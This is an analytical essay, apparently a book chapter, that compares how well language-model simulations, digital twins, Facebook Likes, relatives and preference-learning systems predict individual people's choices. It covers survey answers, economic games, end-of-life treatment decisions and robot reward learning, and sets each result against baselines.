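In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer first talked to each of them for about two hours, following a script that sociologists had written for a different project and adding its own follow-up questions. The script started with the person's life story and moved on to subjects such as race and policing. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average. To simulate a participant, the researchers gave a language model the whole transcript and told it to answer as that person would.

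The participants also answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. They completed a personality questionnaire and played five games for money as well. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The simulations matched participants' original survey answers 69 per cent of the time, while participants repeated their own answers 81 per cent of the time. The study's main result is the ratio of these two figures, a normalised accuracy of 0.85.

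On the same scale, simulations given only a participant's age, sex, race and political ideology scored 0.71. Most of the 0.85 therefore reflected how Americans with those traits tend to answer. A 2026 revision of the study adds more baselines, uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and leaves out 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions.

| What the prediction uses | Answers predicted correctly |
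|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Age, sex, race, party and ideology | 60.4% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predicting the most common answer for everyone already gives a normalised accuracy of 0.75. The five demographic facts add only one point to the raw accuracy, and a statistical model trained on the other participants' answers reached at most 62.1 per cent with those facts. The interview raises accuracy by 9 points over the demographic simulation. The interview and the survey answers together raise it by 12, which closes about two thirds of the gap between the demographic simulation and the participants' own consistency.

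A simulation can, in principle, predict people's answers more accurately than they repeat them. On yes-or-no questions, participants repeated 88 per cent of their answers, which implies that accuracy is limited to about 94 per cent if everyone is equally consistent on every question. The best simulation predicted 84 per cent, so it may have been 10 points below the limit, rather than the 4 points suggested by comparing it with 88 per cent.

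Park and colleagues also ran the kind of test that would have settled the doubts about P-GenRM. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on some participants' answers and tested it on other participants. They gave one version only demographic facts about each person, and the other the person's interview and survey answers. The demographic version predicted 62.2 per cent of answers and the other 75.2 per cent. Both had the same chance to learn how Americans answer these questions, so the 13-point difference comes from information about individuals.

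Not all of this information concerns preferences. The General Social Survey also asks about people's circumstances, and if someone says they are a full-time student, a model can infer that they probably have no supervisor at work. According to Park and colleagues, the interviews contain the answers to about one in ten survey questions and a basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. The interviews were most useful for predicting answers about background, work, religion and class, while other survey answers predicted attitudes better. If an assistant learned from an interview that Ana is a student, it would predict many of her answers better without knowing any more about what she wants.

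### How much of the interview a model needs

When the researchers randomly removed 80 per cent of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. The remaining fifth therefore preserved about three quarters of the gain over demographics. Bullet-point summaries, which kept the facts but not the participants' way of speaking, reached 68.7 per cent, so the model's accuracy came mostly from the facts.

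These figures fit the diminishing returns that the weighting formula predicts. If the gain follows the formula exactly, doubling the length of the interview would add less than half a point. Adding the survey answers raised accuracy by more than 3 points, so adding a different kind of evidence helps more than lengthening the interview. But random deletion leaves fragments from every part of the script, so a 24-minute interview that covered only childhood might do considerably worse.

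The original study concluded that interviews were more effective than surveys, because simulations from survey and game data scored only 0.76. In the revision, surveys and interviews did equally well. The newer model may use survey answers better, but the revision also withheld fewer answers from the model. The original withheld every answer in the same category as the question being predicted, and the revision withheld only the answers to the questions being predicted. A model predicting a person's answer about abortion in one circumstance could therefore see their answer about abortion in another, which helps a great deal.

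A person's answers also do little to predict their other answers without data on how answers correlate in the population. The researchers trained a conventional statistical model to predict a person's answer to each survey question from their other answers, and varied how many other people's answers to that question the model could learn from.

| Other people who had answered the target question | Answers predicted correctly |
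|---|---|
| 25 | 57.6% |
| 100 | 66.9% |
| 200 | 69.8% |
| 841 | 72.6% |

With only 25 other people to learn from, this model did worse than guessing the most common answer, even though it had more than a hundred of the person's own answers. A pretrained language model doesn't need anyone's answers to the target question, because it has learned from its training text which opinions tend to occur together.

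### Choices with real money

Knowing more about a person did not help predict their choices in the games. In one game, a player decides how much of a sum to share with a stranger. In another, players can put money into a common pot that benefits the whole group. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for the demographic simulation, 0.28 for the interview simulation and 0.29 for the one with interview and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. Participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by an average of 0.21. The trained version of Qwen had an error of 0.24, but only by predicting the same choice for nearly everyone.

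In the study, the demographic simulation correlated at 0.56 with the actual choices within one person, across the five games. This kind of correlation can be high without any knowledge of individuals. Suppose Ana rates the importance of honesty, comfort and fame at 9, 6 and 1, and Ben rates them at 8, 5 and 3. A program that predicts 8, 5 and 2 for everyone has a correlation of 0.99 with each of them, but its predictions don't distinguish who cares more about fame. Predicting the same answers for everyone can't produce a high correlation across people, calculated for one question at a time. For the games, that correlation averaged 0.04 with demographics and 0.11 with interviews, while participants' choices correlated with their own later choices at 0.44.

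The interviews contained only a little information about who was generous. People may describe their values sincerely and still act differently when money is at stake, and Park and colleagues suggest that the interviews don't capture how a person's values interact with incentives. An assistant deciding for Ana how much to give away would have poor evidence even after two hours of conversation.

### Digital twins and new questions

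A digital twin is a simulation of a particular person, usually a language model given data about them. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui et al., 2025) introduced a public dataset for building such twins. Over four sessions totalling about 2.4 hours, 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions about their background, personality, abilities and economic preferences, and took part in classic experiments on bias. Each twin received most of one person's answers and predicted that person's behaviour in the experiments and in a study of what people would buy at various prices.

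Each prediction's score was 1 minus its distance from the real answer, with the distance measured as a fraction of the range of possible answers. Twins scored 71.7 per cent and the participants' own repeated answers scored 81.7 per cent, so the twins reached 88 per cent of the participants' own score. But random guesses scored 59.2 per cent, which is 72 per cent of the participants' own score. The study didn't test predictions based only on demographics or on no personal information, so it couldn't show how much the 500 questions contributed.

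Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), a larger team that included four of the dataset's six authors, then supplied these baselines in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a certain article or apply for a certain job.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
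|---|---|---|
| Nothing, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing, the language model's own answers | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

(The language model's own answers show a small correlation because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

The full twins were not measurably more accurate than twins that knew only 14 demographic facts, but they did better on correlation. Peng and colleagues explain the difference with two people who rate a feeling at 2 and 4 out of 7. A demographic model may predict 3 for both, and a full twin may predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is one point off, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order. Correlation is therefore the better measure of how well the twins capture what is individual, and it shows a real but small gain. Squaring the correlations shows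 that full twins explain about 4 per cent of the differences between people, and demographic twins about 2 per cent.

Noise in people's answers can't explain such a low correlation. If people's answers correlated with their own later answers at only 0.5, perfect knowledge of their stable views would still give a correlation of 0.71. Changing the model didn't help much. No version exceeded 0.23, including those using GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a model trained on the dataset. Correlations were higher for questions about personality and social behaviour, and lower for questions about politics and those on which people like to look good. Accuracy was higher for people with more education and income and for political moderates.

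The twins' answers also varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average they were closer to the model's answers without any personal information than to the person's own. Peng and colleagues count this as a distortion, which it is if the aim is to simulate a population. But staying close to the average can be right for predicting one person, because predictions that correlate with the true answers at 0.2 have the smallest squared error when their standard deviation is a fifth as large. Making the twins more distinctive without giving them better information would increase their errors.

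### Why interviews seemed to work better

In their revision, Park and colleagues repeated the comparison between the person and the impersonal model on their own data. Simulations given only demographics agreed with the impersonal model on 75 per cent of General Social Survey questions and with the person on 61 per cent. Simulations given interview and survey answers agreed with the impersonal model on 64 per cent and with the person on 73 per cent, so on this survey they followed the individual more closely.

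Newer models explain at most part of the discrepancy, since the original interview study found a clear gain with GPT-4o. The choice of questions probably matters more. Someone's life story and opinions on policing are closely related to their other social attitudes, and answers about one government programme help to predict answers about another. In the 19 new studies, the known answers were often only remotely related to the new questions, as when personality test results were used to predict someone's attitude to hiring algorithms. The results from the games also support this explanation, because the same interviews gave almost no advantage in predicting how the same people played. If so, a twin built from Ana's political opinions would predict her other political opinions well but would be bad at planning her evenings.

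Three of the interview study's authors have since founded a company that sells simulations of people, and a fourth owns shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but revised the study afterwards. Other researchers can apply for access to the survey answers and simulated responses, but the interviews are not public, so others will find it hard to check how much the transcripts reveal.

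### What Facebook Likes reveal

In 2015, Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell measured how predictions about a person improve with more data. They predicted people's scores on the five main personality traits, which include extraversion and conscientiousness, from the Facebook pages they had liked. *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being* describes the method as a LASSO regression, a linear formula that weights the most informative Likes and ignores the rest. The researchers fitted it to nine tenths of the users, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had a prediction for everyone.

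Colleagues, friends and relatives of some users also rated them on a short questionnaire. The table shows how well these ratings correlated with the users' self-ratings, and how many Likes the computer needed to do better.

| Who judged the user | Correlation with the user's own rating | Likes the computer needed |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 0.27 | 10 |
| Friend or housemate | 0.45 | 70 |
| Family member | 0.50 | 150 |
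| Spouse | 0.58 | 300 |

Prediction accuracy rises quickly with the first Likes and then more slowly. The first 70 Likes explain about 20 per cent of the differences in people's self-ratings, or about 0.3 percentage points per Like. The next 230 add about 13 points, or less than 0.1 per Like. Accuracy was still rising at 300 Likes, as it would if people differed along a few large dimensions and many small ones.

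Always predicting the average person would score zero here, so the baseline is less of a problem than it is for survey accuracy. But Likes also reveal which groups a person belongs to. *Toward Psychoinformatics* describes an earlier study of over 58,000 users, in which Kosinski and his colleagues could infer ethnicity, sexuality or political attitudes from Likes in more than 80 per cent of cases. Some of the accuracy in the table therefore comes from group membership. The comparison also favours the computer, because its formula was trained on many other users to predict self-ratings. A wife who rates her husband as less agreeable than he rates himself is counted as less accurate, even if she is right.

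Claude Opus 5.5 predicted personality from a two-hour interview about as well as the formula did from a typical user's Likes. The correlation across people was 0.56 in both cases, although the questionnaires and participants were different. Neither figure measures knowledge of a person's values. High extraversion makes it more likely that Ana will enjoy a crowded concert, but it doesn't show whether she would skip the concert to visit a sick friend or want doctors to keep her alive after a severe stroke.

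### Relatives who decide for a patient

When patients are unconscious or have dementia, somebody else has to predict what they would have decided. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* and several other recent papers discuss whether software could help. In many countries the usual standard is substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains that this requires a relative or other surrogate to work out what the patient would have decided and then choose it. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, a scoping review from 2025, reports that most people never write an advance directive, and that existing directives often fail to cover the situation that arises.

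In 2006, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler combined 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations and their surrogates tried to guess the answers. The surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. They did no better if patients had chosen them for the role or had discussed their treatment preferences with them beforehand. Part of the explanation is social projection, since surrogates' guesses tend to resemble what they would want for themselves.

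A year later, the same three researchers tested a rule that requires no knowledge of the patient. The rule is that people want treatment if it gives them at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate again, and otherwise don't. In the situations they examined, the rule and the surrogates were each right about 78 per cent of the time, so knowing the patient did not improve average accuracy.

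Relatives still have an advantage that this average hides, because they can identify some of the patients who disagree with the majority. Suppose 70 out of 100 patients would refuse a ventilator in some condition, and relatives guess correctly 68 per cent of the time, both for those patients and for the 30 who would want it. A rule that follows the majority is wrong for all 30 who want the ventilator. Relatives are wrong for 32 patients, but only about 10 of them want it. If letting someone die who wanted to live is worse than prolonging an unwanted treatment, relatives do better despite making more mistakes.

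The same numbers can be used to combine the two sources. When the relative says the patient would refuse the ventilator, the probability of refusal rises from 70 to 83 per cent. When the relative says the patient would want it, the probability of refusal falls to 52 per cent, so the case is almost undecided and worth further enquiry. Where patients are evenly divided, there is no majority to go by, and the relative's judgement is much more useful.

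### Predictors built from other patients

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the Patient Preference Predictor to work from 2007 and to a full proposal by Annette Rid and David Wendler in 2014. They suggested surveying many people about their background, health, general attitudes and experiences, and about which treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want. Rid and Wendler expected it to predict the preferences of an average person at least as accurately as surrogates do.

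How much such a model could improve on the majority's choice depends on the information it is given. In the interview study, predictions from demographic facts were between one and three points more accurate than guessing the most common answer, and there is no obvious reason to expect a much larger gain for decisions about ventilators. Attitudes and experiences would probably add more, but a hospital would have to get these from the patient in advance, and it could ask about treatment directly at the same time. The model would still help with situations that nobody thought to ask about.

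The best-known objection concerns autonomy. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* reports critics' view that a treatment decision should rest on the patient's own values, not on correlations with race, age or income. Two women with identical values might receive different treatment because one of them is religious or lives in another state. Defenders can answer that the correlation is only evidence of what the patient wants, and that a relative's guess also relies on general impressions of people like her. This answer works as long as anything known about the patient herself can outweigh the statistics and doctors don't treat the computer's estimate as final.

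### Predictors built from the patient's own words

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, respond to this objection with the P4, a language model trained further on one patient's own material, such as emails, social media posts and earlier medical decisions. Its predictions would rest on what this patient has written and done, and surrogates would not bear the whole responsibility for the decision. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* emphasizes how stressful that responsibility is, and points out that there is often no medically best option, so the choice depends on how the patient would weigh risks and benefits.

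Few people write much about ventilators. A relative could read whatever a patient had written about them, but if she wrote nothing, the P4 has to infer her wishes from remarks on other subjects. The digital-twin results suggest that such inferences are weak when the subjects are very different. The interview results are more encouraging, but those transcripts covered people's lives systematically, which a collection of emails doesn't. Old messages may also express views that the patient has since abandoned. Earp and colleagues call the P4 technically feasible. One can clearly be built, but that doesn't show that its predictions would be more accurate than assuming the patient wants what most people choose.

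A language model may also be biased about medicine. In one Twin-2K-500 experiment, participants imagined a flu that kills 10 per cent of those who catch it, and a vaccine that prevents the flu but kills 5 per cent of those who take it. About 45 per cent of participants refused the vaccine, but only 4 per cent of their twins did, although each twin was given hundreds of the person's answers. In another experiment, participants judged a surgeon's decision more harshly when the patient died, while the twins approved of it either way. Toubia and colleagues wonder whether twins trust the medical profession more than people do. A model with this bias, used in many hospitals, would wrongly predict that thousands of patients would accept treatment, whereas relatives' mistakes vary from family to family.

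Supporters can fairly reply that the alternative is a relative who is wrong about a third of the time, and that a family could use a P4 as one more opinion. To test whether that opinion would help, researchers could ask people about a range of treatments, ask them again some months later, and compare how well a P4, a relative and the majority's choice predict the answers. They should also run the P4 on a stranger's emails instead of the patient's own writings. If it did equally well, the personal writings would be adding nothing. A high score would be hard to interpret without these baselines. For example, if patients repeat 80 per cent of their own choices, the relatives in the 2006 review already have a normalised accuracy of 0.85, the same as the interview simulations.

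## Learning one person's preferences from scratch

The interview simulations and digital twins started from pretrained language models, which already contained information about what a concert is, how people feel about pain and which opinions tend to go together. A system that didn't start from a pretrained model would have to learn all of this from Ana.

### Three starting points

A *data-only learner* learns from one person's behaviour using a general method, with no data from other people and no assumptions about humans. A *hand-built learner* also has no data from other people, but its developers give it assumptions about how people choose, such as the Bradley–Terry model, or a short list of things people may care about. An *adapted model* is a pretrained model that developers adjust to one person, either by training it further or by giving it information about that person as input.

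Strictly speaking, only the data-only learner starts from scratch. It might learn to predict what Ana will do, but without assumptions about humans it couldn't distinguish her preferences from her mistakes. Robotics researchers use "from scratch" more loosely, for any reward model without pretraining, so most of the models they describe this way are hand-built.

### How much data one person supplies

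In 2007, Matthias Mehl and colleagues estimated from recordings that students in the United States and Mexico spoke about 16,000 words a day. At that rate, a person speaks about 410 million words in 70 years (16,000 × 365 × 70). Writing adds little for most people, since even typing 1,000 words a day for 60 years would add only 22 million.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The table assumes 1.5 tokens per word.

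| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Works of one philosopher, Daniel Dennett, used to adapt a model | 3 million |
| Everything one person says in 70 years | 610 million |
| Training text of GPT-3 (2020) | 300 billion |
| Training text of Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025) | 36 trillion |

Qwen3's training text is therefore about 59,000 times as long as everything one person says in a lifetime. This comparison makes the task look harder than it is, because language models need far more text than children do to learn a language. A child hears something like 100 million words by the age of 13 and speaks fluently long before then. But children start with a human brain, so they don't learn from data alone.

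Nobody has a good count of the choices people make, because it depends on what counts as a choice. If Ana makes 100 deliberate choices a day, she makes 2.6 million in 70 years. If each provides 0.19 bits, the earlier figure for a noisy answer, they provide about 490,000 bits in total, or 60 kilobytes. This is over 16,000 times the 30 bits needed to place her on ten known dimensions, but it is very little for a learner that also has to discover what those dimensions are and how to recognise a crowd, a joke or a comfortable room. Her 410 million words contain far more information, but a system has to learn the language before it can use what they reveal about her wishes.

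### A backflip in an hour

Hand-built learners have succeeded at narrow tasks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used a reward model with no pretraining to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The reward model learned from 900 comparisons, which they made themselves in less than an hour.

The robot begins with more or less random movements. A person watches two clips of one or two seconds each and picks the better one. A neural network learns a reward that explains these choices, and the robot practises to earn more of it. The cycle then repeats with clips of the new behaviour. The method assumes that a clip's reward is the sum of the rewards at each moment, that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, and that they answer at random 10 per cent of the time.

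An hour was enough partly because rewards for such robots can be simple. The team also tested eight standard robot tasks, in which the true reward depends only on distances, positions and velocities, mostly as a weighted sum. A reward with 15 weights, each taking 4 bits to describe, would take 60 bits. A person who answers at random 10 per cent of the time gives a wrong answer 5 per cent of the time, so each answer can carry up to 0.71 bits, and 900 answers can carry about 640. A backflip probably needs a more complicated reward than a weighted sum, but 640 bits is more than ten times what the 15 weights need.

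The robot also learns most of what it needs, such as how to push off and land, by practising in the simulator without human help. People judge less than 1 per cent of what it does. The reward model doesn't have to be right about every possible movement either, because people keep correcting it on the movements the robot is currently making. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all the comparisons before training, one system playing the video game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

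Harder tasks took more comparisons. The team collected 5,500 human comparisons for each of seven Atari games, in which the reward model had to work from images of the screen. The system learned some of the games well, but it never got past the first level of Q*bert.

These experiments show that a system can learn a goal from one person without pretraining, but they don't show that it can learn how that person differs from others. Contractors on the standard tasks received a short description of the goal before they compared any clips, and almost anyone would probably have picked similar clips for the backflip.

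Taste matters more in acrobatic flying. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, trained a drone to fly continuous vertical loops from 1,000 comparisons by one annotator. Labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes, and the result worked on a real 220-gram drone. With the same settings, the drone also learned to fly a vertical figure of eight.

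The same annotator had earlier written a formula for rewarding the loop. When the annotator preferred one of two flights, the formula gave that flight the higher reward only 60.7 per cent of the time. Merk and colleagues think it missed qualities such as smoothness and timing, which are easy to see but hard to put into a formula. They didn't measure how often the annotator would repeat a choice, so noise may explain some of the disagreement. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the annotator would then have repeated only about 52 per cent of choices, barely more than chance.

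So a learner can find a preference in a person's choices that the person failed to describe. We don't know whether this preference was personal, because only one annotator judged the flights. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) describes a system that fits a separate reward model to each of several evaluators, then trains a final model on the majority vote of these models about which behaviour is better. The voting removes most of what is personal to each evaluator.

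### What pretraining saves

Learning from comparisons takes a lot of a person's time when a robot has to handle objects. One method without pretraining needed 25,000 comparisons to learn to open a drawer. At four seconds each, they would take a person 28 hours.

In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) reduced the feedback needed to teach a robot a new task by a factor of 20. They first trained the reward model on ten other tasks, such as opening windows, to find initial settings from which a few more training steps are enough to fit any of those tasks. The model then starts each new task from these settings. In simulation, the robot succeeded close to 100 per cent of the time on nearly all of the six new tasks.

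Most of the comparisons in these experiments came from a program that knew each task's true reward. Pretraining used thousands of comparisons for each earlier task, so the method reduces the work only for someone who already has such data. When people made the comparisons, they often couldn't tell the two clips apart, because the system chose comparisons on which its reward models disagreed, and these clips tended to look almost identical. Hejna and Sadigh therefore let people skip comparisons and chose more of the clips at random.

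By 2026, researchers had also reduced the number of human comparisons needed for pretraining. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 for each earlier task, usually with two or three earlier tasks, and none for the new one. It represents each comparison by the difference between the two movements. For a new pair of movements, it finds earlier pairs that play a similar role and copies their labels. It gives a copied label less weight if the matching pairs have conflicting labels or if the new pair is unlike anything in the earlier data.

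Robots trained this way did as well as robots trained with labels from the new task's true reward, and sometimes better. With the same small amount of earlier data, Hejna and Sadigh's method did poorly, even with 100 human comparisons on the new task. When the earlier tasks used a different robot, PrefO2O's performance fell by only 5 to 15 percentage points.

The preferences that transfer here seem to be mainly shared ones. Wang and colleagues give the examples of reaching for an object efficiently, avoiding unnecessary movements and holding things steadily, which nearly everyone wants from a robot. They also measured success by each task's standard goal, not by whether a particular person liked the result. If one person had made all the earlier comparisons, the method might carry that person's taste over to the new task, but they didn't test this.

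Other recent systems rely on even broader pretraining. *CLIFT* (2026) starts from a model trained on images and text, calibrates its rewards with 100 human comparisons, and uses one reward model for all tasks. *Robometer* (2026) trains a general reward model by comparing videos of robots doing many tasks, so developers don't need new demonstrations for each task.

These robotics methods need fewer comparisons because they learn from other tasks. A personalised chatbot would learn from other people instead, and the reduction may be of similar size. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) introduced PReF, which gives each user personal weights on a shared set of rewards. To reach the same performance, PReF needed 25 times less data than a separate reward model for each user. A learner with no pretraining would probably do worse than the separate models, because reward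 models for text usually start from a pretrained language model.

### Models of a single person

The nearest thing to a data-only learner is a network that Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained in 2024. They used 61 hours of video and speech from a camera that one child wore on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned to match video frames with what people said at that moment. Given a word and four pictures, it picked the right picture about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. It scored about 35 per cent on pictures of objects against a plain background, which looked quite different from its training data.

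Learning from such recordings is difficult because people often talk about things that are not in view. *Objects Before Words* (2026) points out that the original network used a single video frame for each utterance, although the object may have appeared a moment earlier or later, so its model also uses neighbouring frames. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) describes a model that goes through a child's recordings only once, in chronological order, and still learns words. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, repeated the original experiment with recordings from several children. Each child's data were enough for a network to learn word meanings, though the networks differed.

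These networks show that a general learning method can learn something about the world from one person's experience, without pretraining on data from other people. But what they learned is shared, since "ball" means the same to every English speaker. They could learn it from one child's experience because that child heard other people talking. One person's experience contains a lot of data about others, while a record of that person's own choices contains much less. The networks also learned nothing about preferences, since they might connect the word "ball" with the right picture but weren't trained to predict whether the child wanted the ball.

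Models of adult writers come closer to representing an individual. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate small language model from scratch on the books of each of eight authors, including Jane Austen and Mark Twain. Each model learned from 643,041 tokens, about as much as a person says in four weeks. The researchers then tested every model on a held-out book by each author, and the model trained on that author always predicted the book best.

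The models had learned the authors' writing styles rather than their preferences. When Stropkay and colleagues hid all the content words and left only words such as "the" and "of", whose use reveals little about a person's values, the models could still reliably recognise five of the eight authors. The models were also far too small to answer a question about what Austen would have chosen.

A model adapted to one person can answer questions as that person might. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on about 2 million words by Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and had the model answer each one four times. Experts on his work tried to pick his answer out of the five and succeeded 51 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

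The imitation is impressive, but the test measures whether an answer sounds like Dennett, not whether he would agree with it. A model could write in his style while taking a position he rejects, or express his view in a style unlike his. Some of the failed answers sounded like a different philosopher, possibly because GPT-3 had learned from text by many philosophers before it learned from Dennett's.

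*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports a larger test of imitation, using 30 versions of GPT-4o, each trained further on one author's writing. Readers compared passages by these models with imitations by trained writers. This tests style and the readers' preferences but doesn't test whether the models capture the author's preferences. The interview simulations are better evidence about what a person thinks, because researchers compared them with that person's own answers. The simulations also needed far fewer words per person than the Dennett model, though they started from much stronger pretrained models.

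### People far from the average

Pretraining gives a system a starting estimate that suits most people, which could make it worse for someone unusual. The weighting formula shows when this happens. Suppose the assistant again estimates u, the difference between Ana's liking for concerts and the average person's. If it gives her own ratings a weight of w, its average squared error for a person with a particular u is

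(1 − w)² × u² + w² × s/n

The first term comes from pulling the estimate towards the average, and the second from noise. The table compares this error with s/n, the error from using only her ratings, when t is 1 and s is 4.

| Ratings from the person | Error using only their ratings | Error with the average included, typical person (u = 0) | Error with the average included, unusual person (u = 3) | People for whom including the average is worse |
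|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.16 | 5.92 | 1% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 2.50 | 8% |
| 36 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 15% |

Including the average reduces the error for most people, but increases it for people far enough from the average. As people provide more ratings, the share whose error increases rises towards 16 per cent, but their added error shrinks. A system tuned to minimise its average error will therefore make larger errors for unusual people, particularly when it has few ratings from them.

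But besides a starting estimate, a pretrained model contains information about what concerts and crowds are and what people mean when they talk about them. This information helps with an unusual person as much as with a typical one. If Ana says she would rather spend a month alone in a lighthouse than an evening at a party, an adapted model can use what it has learned from other people who love solitude, while a data-only learner would have to work out what a lighthouse is. The pull towards the average is most harmful when someone's preferences are rare in the training data and the person hasn't yet revealed them.

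Hejna and Sadigh's robots provide a simple example of this pull. When the task was to close a door, the reward model without pretraining made some progress from human feedback, probably because the robot found that it could slam its arm into the door. Pretraining had instead favoured grasping the handle first, as in the earlier tasks. Hejna and Sadigh concluded that pretraining can sometimes restrict a reward model too much, and expected training from scratch to work better on a task very unlike the earlier ones. The same may be true of a person very unlike the people in a model's training data, though a robot's task is only an analogy for a person.

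The evidence about people is less direct. Digital twins were more accurate for political moderates. This may be because the twins' answers stay too close to the average, but it may also be because moderates' answers vary less and are easier to predict. A researcher could separate these explanations by asking people the same questions twice, grouping them by how far their stable answers are from the average, and comparing the twins' error in each group with the noise in that group's answers.

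Some apparent personalisation also comes from general information. *Less Is Personal* (2026) gave a language model a short profile based on a user's history, which improved its predictions of what the user had written by 0.041 per token. Replacing the history with another user's on similar subjects reduced the improvement to 0.024, nearly three fifths of the original benefit. The replacement lowered an index of overall quality only from 100.0 to 99.1. The comparison left out the 12.5 per cent of records without a good match, which may include some of the most unusual users.

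Personal training can also make a model worse when there is little data. *Aplaud* (2026) compares a personalised model with a non-personalised one on two datasets. With all of each user's data, the personalised model was more accurate, scoring 68.4 per cent against 65.2 on one dataset and 79.4 against 72.1 on the other. With only a tenth of the data, its accuracy fell to 63.3 and 69.1 per cent, below the non-personalised model on both. The likely cause, as with Reward Basis Decomposition's losses on new users, is that the model fitted noise. The remedy is to pull each user's model more strongly towards the average, which is most likely to harm people with unusual preferences.

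Gârbacea claims that personalisation serves people with minority preferences better without making anyone else worse off. This isn't guaranteed, since personalisation on too little data lowered overall accuracy in *Aplaud*. To serve both groups better, a system could start near the average but move away quickly when a person gives clear evidence of being different, such as a direct statement. It could also ask unusual people more questions, because the average predicts their answers poorly.

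The pull towards the average can also affect the data that a system collects later. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which writers partly adopt the style of their AI assistants, while the assistants learn from what the writers produce. If each assistant's updates include some feedback specific to its user, the assistants can stay different. Without such feedback, they all end up with the same style, however different the writers were at the start. This is a theoretical result about writing, but something similar could happen to preferences. If Ana's assistant always suggests the film and she usually accepts because it is easier, her record will fill with films, and a system that learns from it will infer that she likes what most people like.
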